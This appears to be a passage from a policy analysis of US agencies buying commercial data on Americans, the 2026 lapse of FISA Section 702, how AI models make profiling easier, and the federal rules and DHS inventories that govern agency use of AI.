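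The opportunity has not yet led to a ban. *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done* (Bullis, 2026) reports that seven Senate Republicans voted in June to block debate on a bipartisan deal to renew the law. The law lapsed on June 12, for the first time since Congress passed it in 2008, but the surveillance continued because a special court had approved another year of collection in March. The Brennan Center calculates that this approval lasts until March 17, 2027.

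The lapse could help either side in the bargaining. In *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that Congress now has time to close the loopholes without a deadline. But the deadline also gave reformers leverage, and the agencies have lost little so far.

In November, the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would put American lives at risk. One Republican senator spoke of adding it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass anyway. Baratta (2026) notes in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that the incoming Democratic majority would be more likely to reform the program. But Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that two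 senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, are pushing for renewal before the new Congress arrives.

On November 12, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other groups objected to using the defense bill this way. They asked for laws requiring a warrant to search Americans' messages and closing the data broker loophole, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net. As of November 18, negotiators had not settled whether the defense bill would include Section 702. Congress does not appear to have voted on a purchase ban in 2026.

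Defenders of the program can point out that the FBI's searches for Americans have already fallen, by its own count, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. These figures don't cover purchased data, for which the FBI publishes no comparable count.

### The case for letting agencies buy

Intelligence officials say they need the data. ODNI writes that it "often provides critical intelligence value", that agencies obtain it lawfully, and that foreign adversaries can buy it too. The 2022 report also found that such information "clearly provides intelligence value", but warned that the same data could help someone blackmail or harass people (quoted in Chin, 2023).

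Agencies have a good practical reason to buy data. It can help investigators before they have a suspect, while to get a warrant they have to know roughly whom or what they are looking for. In the January 6 prosecutions, the Justice Department told a court that it had used location histories from thousands of devices inside the Capitol, some of them from commercial data aggregators. Investigators could have sought a warrant for such a specific place and time, but it would be much harder to get one for a general search for unusual movements, the kind that most worries Ayoub's side.

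The Brennan Center answers three objections to a ban. One is that the government should be able to buy what any company can. The Center replies that a company cannot arrest, deport or tax anyone. Ayoub adds that ODNI has already accepted that agencies should be treated differently, because its framework puts limits on them that private buyers do not face. This answer is persuasive, and it does not rule out limits on companies, which the paper says Congress should also consider.

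The second objection is that China could still buy Americans' data while U.S. agencies could not. The paper cites Justice Department rules that limit the sale of sensitive data to China, Russia and several other countries. Those rules may be hard to enforce once data has passed through several brokers. But even if China can still get the data, letting the FBI buy it too does not protect Americans from China.

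Police groups and their allies also say that a ban would endanger public safety. The Brennan Center replies that officers needed legal process to get this kind of information until quite recently, and that opponents have offered no evidence that this requirement made the public less safe. The request for evidence is fair, since the agencies know which cases the purchases helped to solve. But the old rules were never tested against app data as detailed as today's, which did not exist for most of that time. A list of cases in which agencies bought data and could not have obtained a warrant would help to settle the dispute, but neither side has produced one.

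### Why AI raises the stakes

A large set of location records is of little use if nobody has time to read it. Software from companies such as Palantir has long been able to link datasets, usually by finding a name or phone number that appears in both. In her article, Patel argues that large language models remove much of the remaining work. They can read uncategorized reports, transcripts and posts, and identify people without a shared name or number. In the studies she cites, AI agents matched pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in interviews from which researchers had removed identifying details.

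An analyst could also start with an opinion and ask for the people who hold it. Patel imagines someone asking which people in a dataset have "unAmerican" views or are likely to attend a protest against ICE. Models can infer political leanings from text that never states them, so people could be listed without having said anything political.

She also warns that models make mistakes and are too confident in them. Some of her evidence is dated, including an OpenAI report on a 2023 model, and newer models are probably more reliable. But progress in AI makes the profiling she worries about a bigger problem, because a model that makes fewer mistakes is better at working out who someone is.

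In 2026 the issue became a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted to replace that limit with permission for "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, the Pentagon moved to blacklist it from defense contracts, and the company sued. According to a New York Times story that EPIC cites, the government wanted to use Claude on bulk commercial data about Americans, such as their locations and web browsing.

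A Pentagon official said the restriction was unnecessary because the law already forbids mass surveillance of Americans. Patel replies that this depends on what counts as surveillance, since the Pentagon excludes data it has bought. *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Patel, 2026) extends her argument to data that agencies collect under their foreign intelligence powers. Outside the left, the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also says that AI makes it more important to close the data broker loophole.

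Ayoub has not made Patel's argument in detail under his own name. He does not mention AI in his 2024 article on the framework. The unsigned Brennan Center paper says, in a short paragraph, that AI lets agencies build "a comprehensive picture of Americans' private lives".

Patel's argument also suggests that the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act may be too narrow. It would stop agencies from buying location data and certain communications records, but a model can infer a person's politics from public posts, which agencies can often collect without buying them. Preventing that kind of profiling would require limits on how agencies use data they already have, as well as on what they can buy.

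## What rules bind federal agencies that use AI, and what do they leave out?

Federal rules on AI already place some limits on how agencies use the data they hold. Most civilian agencies must publish a list of their AI uses, called an AI use-case inventory, and take precautions with the uses most likely to affect people's rights or safety. But the rules largely exempt intelligence and military systems, and they let each agency decide which of its tools need the precautions. The criticisms of the civilian rules come from Ayoub's colleagues, mainly Rachel Levinson-Waldman, Spencer Reynolds and Faiza Patel.

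### From Trump's first order to his second term

Trump's Executive Order 13960, from December 2020, introduced the inventories and told agencies to retire AI systems that they could not bring into line with its principles. Congress then required the inventories by statute in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. Patel (2023) explained in *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to a group of senators, that the act exempts the intelligence agencies entirely and excuses the Defense Department from the inventories. Other agencies must publish theirs only "to the extent practicable".

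Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, led to stricter rules, which OMB set out in memo M-24-10 five months later. Agencies had to identify "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI and apply minimum safeguards, such as real-world testing, human oversight and monitoring for discrimination. If an agency missed the deadline for applying them to a tool, it had to stop using that tool, unless OMB granted an extension or the agency's chief AI officer waived a safeguard. In *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, Tobin-Miyaji (2024) found that only about half of agencies had published the compliance plans due in September 2024.

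Biden's order exempted national security systems, the computer systems the government uses for intelligence, military or similar work. A national security memorandum covered those in October 2024. Its accompanying framework banned some uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, and set safeguards for other risky uses. The framework did not require agencies to tell the public what AI they were using.

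| Rule | Main duty for agencies | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13960 (2020) | Publish AI uses every year | In force |
| Advancing American AI Act (2022) | Publish AI uses, now by statute | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Strengthen protections, mostly under OMB's direction | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| OMB memo M-24-10 (2024) | Safeguard rights- and safety-impacting AI by December 1, 2024 | OMB replaced it in April 2025 |
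| National security memorandum (2024) | Follow a separate framework for intelligence and national security systems | Trump issued his own memorandum, NSPM-11, in 2026 |
| OMB memo M-25-21 (2025) | Safeguard "high-impact" AI by April 3, 2026 | In force |

### How much did Trump reverse?

Trump revoked Biden's order, but the 2025 memo "largely carried over" the earlier protections, according to Froude (2026) in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*. Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal group critical of the administration, and the rest of her article attacks DHS, so she has no obvious reason to exaggerate how much the memo kept. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, has also found continuity between the 2025 memo and its predecessor.

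DHS also seems to have applied them in a similar way. In December 2024 it marked 39 of its 158 active AI uses, about a quarter, as affecting rights or safety. In January 2026 it marked about the same share, 51 of 205, as high-impact.

The 2024 memo included an explicit instruction for agencies to check whether an AI tool worked worse for some demographic groups. The 2025 memo does not repeat it, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

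The new memo also gave agencies a later deadline to comply. In May 2025, ICE began using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from their faces and fingerprints. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that eight months later, ICE had not finished an impact assessment or set up a way for people to appeal. The 2024 memo's deadline had passed before ICE began using the app, so under that memo ICE would have needed an extension or a waiver, but the 2025 memo gave it until April 2026.

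### The "principal basis" test

Both memos require the safeguards when an AI tool's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. They presume that uses in certain areas, such as law enforcement, meet this test, but an agency's chief AI officer can decide that a particular tool does not meet it. Eric Hysen, who held that post at DHS under Biden, made that decision for 27 uses in 2024 and explained some of his reasoning in *AI at DHS* (Hysen 2024).

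One of the 27 was the AI in CBP's surveillance towers along the border, which identifies whether an object detected by the sensors is a person. Hysen decided that its output was not a principal basis for any decision or action, because agents look at every alert before they act. He would have decided differently if the AI had predicted whether someone belonged to a smuggling group, or if alerts had sent agents out automatically. He still told CBP to apply the safeguards because of public interest in the towers.

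Levinson-Waldman and Reynolds rejected this reasoning in a January 2025 Just Security article, *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*. They pointed out that *a* principal basis need only be an important factor, not the main one. The towers exist to start a chain of events that ends with agents finding and detaining people. Froude adds that agents cannot watch the entire border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

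The critics seem to read the text more accurately. Still, an agent who looks at the picture can easily tell a person from a cow, so human review should catch most false alarms. The safeguards would probably help more with a tool whose output an officer cannot check by eye.

ICE's Hurricane Score was that kind of tool. It rated people ICE had released under electronic or other monitoring from one to five on how likely they were to abscond, using factors such as past violations and time in the program. An officer had no simple way to tell whether a four should have been a two. Officers made the final decision, as they do with the towers, but Hysen still classified the score as rights-impacting because it was one of many factors in their decisions.

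That classification led Hysen's team to find that ICE was not testing the score enough for bias, although ICE had been using it since 2019. The team compared the scores with who had actually absconded and found no meaningful difference in accuracy by age, gender or nation of origin. Levinson-Waldman and Reynolds called this an important role for a chief AI officer but noted that other risks remained, such as high scores for people who were unlikely to abscond. ICE had retired the tool by July 2026. The 2024 memo contained an explicit instruction for agencies to look for this kind of gap in testing, which the 2025 memo omits.

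If being one of many factors is enough, other tools should count too. Palantir's ELITE extracts addresses from records such as warrants to help ICE find people to deport. DHS says its output is just "normalized address data" and not a principal basis for a decision. But an address seems unlikely to be a minor factor when ICE decides which home to go to. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) also cites internal ICE materials suggesting that ELITE maps potential targets and rates how likely an address is to be current, as well as sworn testimony and reporting that ICE has used it to find "target rich" areas.

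A tool can also fall outside the rules because it does not count as AI. ICE's Risk Classification Assessment recommends whether to detain someone after an immigration arrest. It follows fixed rules that people wrote, so Hysen left it off the inventory. Its recommendation may matter as much to the person in custody as one from a model that learned from data.

### What the DHS counts cover

DHS listed 67 AI uses in 2023 and 158 in 2024. In January 2026 it published its 2025 list, and Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reported 238 uses "being deployed". These figures don't measure the same thing.

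| List | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 67 | All entries, including ideas that DHS never carried out and technology that was not AI |
| 2024 | 158 | Active uses. Of the 39 that affected rights or safety, DHS had deployed 29 and was preparing 10 |
| 2025 | 238 | Apparently all entries, including inactive ones |
| 2025 | 205 | Active uses by FedScoop's count: 51 high-impact, 46 that DHS presumed high-impact but then cleared, and 108 others |

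Nextgov describes the tools as "at various levels of deployment". The inventory has separate stages for tools in preparation and tools that DHS has retired, according to the *Glossary* of an unofficial guide to it. The fairest comparison is probably between active uses, which grew by about 30 percent from the 2024 list to the 2025 list. Comparing 238 with 158 would instead give an increase of 51 percent.

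DHS also left 66 uses out of its AI inventory that it should have listed, including ICE's facial recognition system, according to its inspector general. Other omissions follow the rules. DHS does not list uses by its intelligence units or within national security systems, most research, or ordinary commercial software used unmodified for routine work, according to *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025). The inventory therefore omits the Office of Intelligence and Analysis, which monitors Americans' social media.

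Other agencies' lists are incomplete too. FedScoop reported in 2026 that the FBI has 139 approved AI uses, more than twice as many as its public inventory shows. At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), 65 of the 126 active uses in June 2025 were research projects or too sensitive to publish, according to *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

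### What DHS changed in 2026

DHS posted a revised list in July 2026, three months after OMB's deadline for the safeguards. By then it had filled in most of the missing information on high-impact tools, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). It also named the vendor, risks and precautions for a translation tool that ICE uses in immigration interviews. DHS now calls the tool high-impact, but in 2024 it decided that what appears to be the same tool did not affect rights, and Levinson-Waldman and Reynolds objected. ICE had been using the tool for a year before DHS disclosed this in the inventory.

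In other revisions, CBP decided that an identity tool for travelers was no longer high-impact, gave no reason, and deleted what it had written about the safeguards. ICE moved its license plate reader back to the "pilot" stage, although the reader had been in operation since September 2025. OMB exempts limited pilots from the minimum safeguards and asks agencies to apply them only where practicable.

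Even a complete entry can contain very little information. In the revised list, ICE says it has "sufficient monitoring protocols" for Mobile Fortify but gives no results or error rate. ICE also says it does not test or evaluate the matching models, which CBP operates.

GAO found in February that the January inventory contained the required information. In October, Levinson-Waldman and the political scientist Eoghan Stafford argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and ICE have not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. According to EconoTimes, they think the inventory gives too little detail for the public to judge what particular systems do or what risks they pose. GAO checked whether the information was there, not whether it was useful, so its finding does little to answer their criticism.

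### What the Brennan Center wants instead

The Brennan Center (2023) commented on the 2024 memo in December 2023, while OMB was still drafting it. It objected most strongly to the national security exemption, because the exemption covers agencies that work largely inside the United States. In 2020, for example, DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis compiled dossiers on racial justice protesters. The Center asked for "comparable" protections for national security programs, which would leave room to adapt the rules.

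The FBI's facial recognition system shows why the exemption matters. GAO found in 2016 that the bureau had not tested how often the system matched the wrong person. According to Patel, the FBI said the system only produced leads and so could not produce false positives. DHS's argument about human review is similar, in that both agencies treat the human check as a reason not to examine the technology. But reviewers cannot know how skeptical to be if they don't know how often the technology is wrong.

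The Center also wanted to make secrecy harder to claim. Agencies would have to:

- disclose a system's existence, purpose, capabilities and rules unless a law or government-wide policy clearly forbids it
- stop withholding information that is already public
- justify each exemption to OMB, which would publish the number of exemptions every year

OMB kept the national security exemption in the final memo, but DHS voluntarily did part of what the Center wanted. In 2024 it published at least some information about every AI use the memo covered, including sensitive ones it had previously kept off the list. That suggests the Center's default was workable, at least for a willing department.

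In her statement, Patel asked Congress to extend the OMB safeguards to intelligence agencies and national security systems, and to give people a better way to challenge decisions that rest on AI. She also wanted either a new independent oversight body or a wider role for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs. The Brennan Center and the American Civil Liberties Union sent that board joint comments on national security AI in July 2024. Six months later, Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. A president could do the same to a new body unless Congress protected its members from removal and the courts upheld that protection.

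A new DHS policy strengthens the case for a statute. The policy, which took effect in September 2026, keeps a ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance. But it lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, including that ban, according to Wilkinson's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Levinson-Waldman called this "a loophole big enough to drive a truck through". Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, noted that a waiver needs no independent review, never expires and need not be disclosed to Congress or the public. The policy does require waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so a DHS official could not waive the ban if Congress wrote it into law.

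The Brennan Center also asked Congress for an independent authority and binding standards in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), but that proposal is about testing companies' most advanced models, not how agencies use AI.

### The case for speed and secrecy

Strict rules can delay useful tools. DHS says facial recognition saves investigators from searching for images by hand, and some of those investigations involve children in danger. CBP Translate, which officers use for informal conversations with people who don't speak English, could not meet the 2024 safeguards in time. Without an extension from OMB, CBP would have had to switch it off, and travelers would have lost a way to communicate with officers.

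The safeguards do not seem to have slowed DHS much. By mid-December 2024, 24 of its 29 deployed rights- or safety-impacting tools complied. The other five had extensions, and Hysen had issued no waivers. The number of active uses kept growing afterward. These figures leave out any tools that employees never proposed because of the paperwork, and smaller agencies may find compliance harder. But anyone who blames the rules for slow adoption should be able to name useful tools that the rules stopped, and there are no examples in DHS's own account of 2024.

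Some secrecy is necessary. Smugglers who knew what the border towers tend to miss could use that to plan their routes, and a list of an intelligence agency's tools could help a foreign government avoid them. But CBP took this argument too far in 2024. It gave the same paragraph for every rights- or safety-impacting tool that had no extension, saying that information about the risks "may be law enforcement sensitive".

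One of those tools was CBP One, a phone app that asylum seekers used to make appointments at the border. Anyone could download it, and DHS had already published a detailed privacy assessment of its AI. Under the Brennan Center's proposal, the public would know that the towers and the app exist, what they are for and what rules govern them, but CBP could keep the towers' weak spots secret. Someone outside CBP would then need access to the secret information, because the public could not check it.
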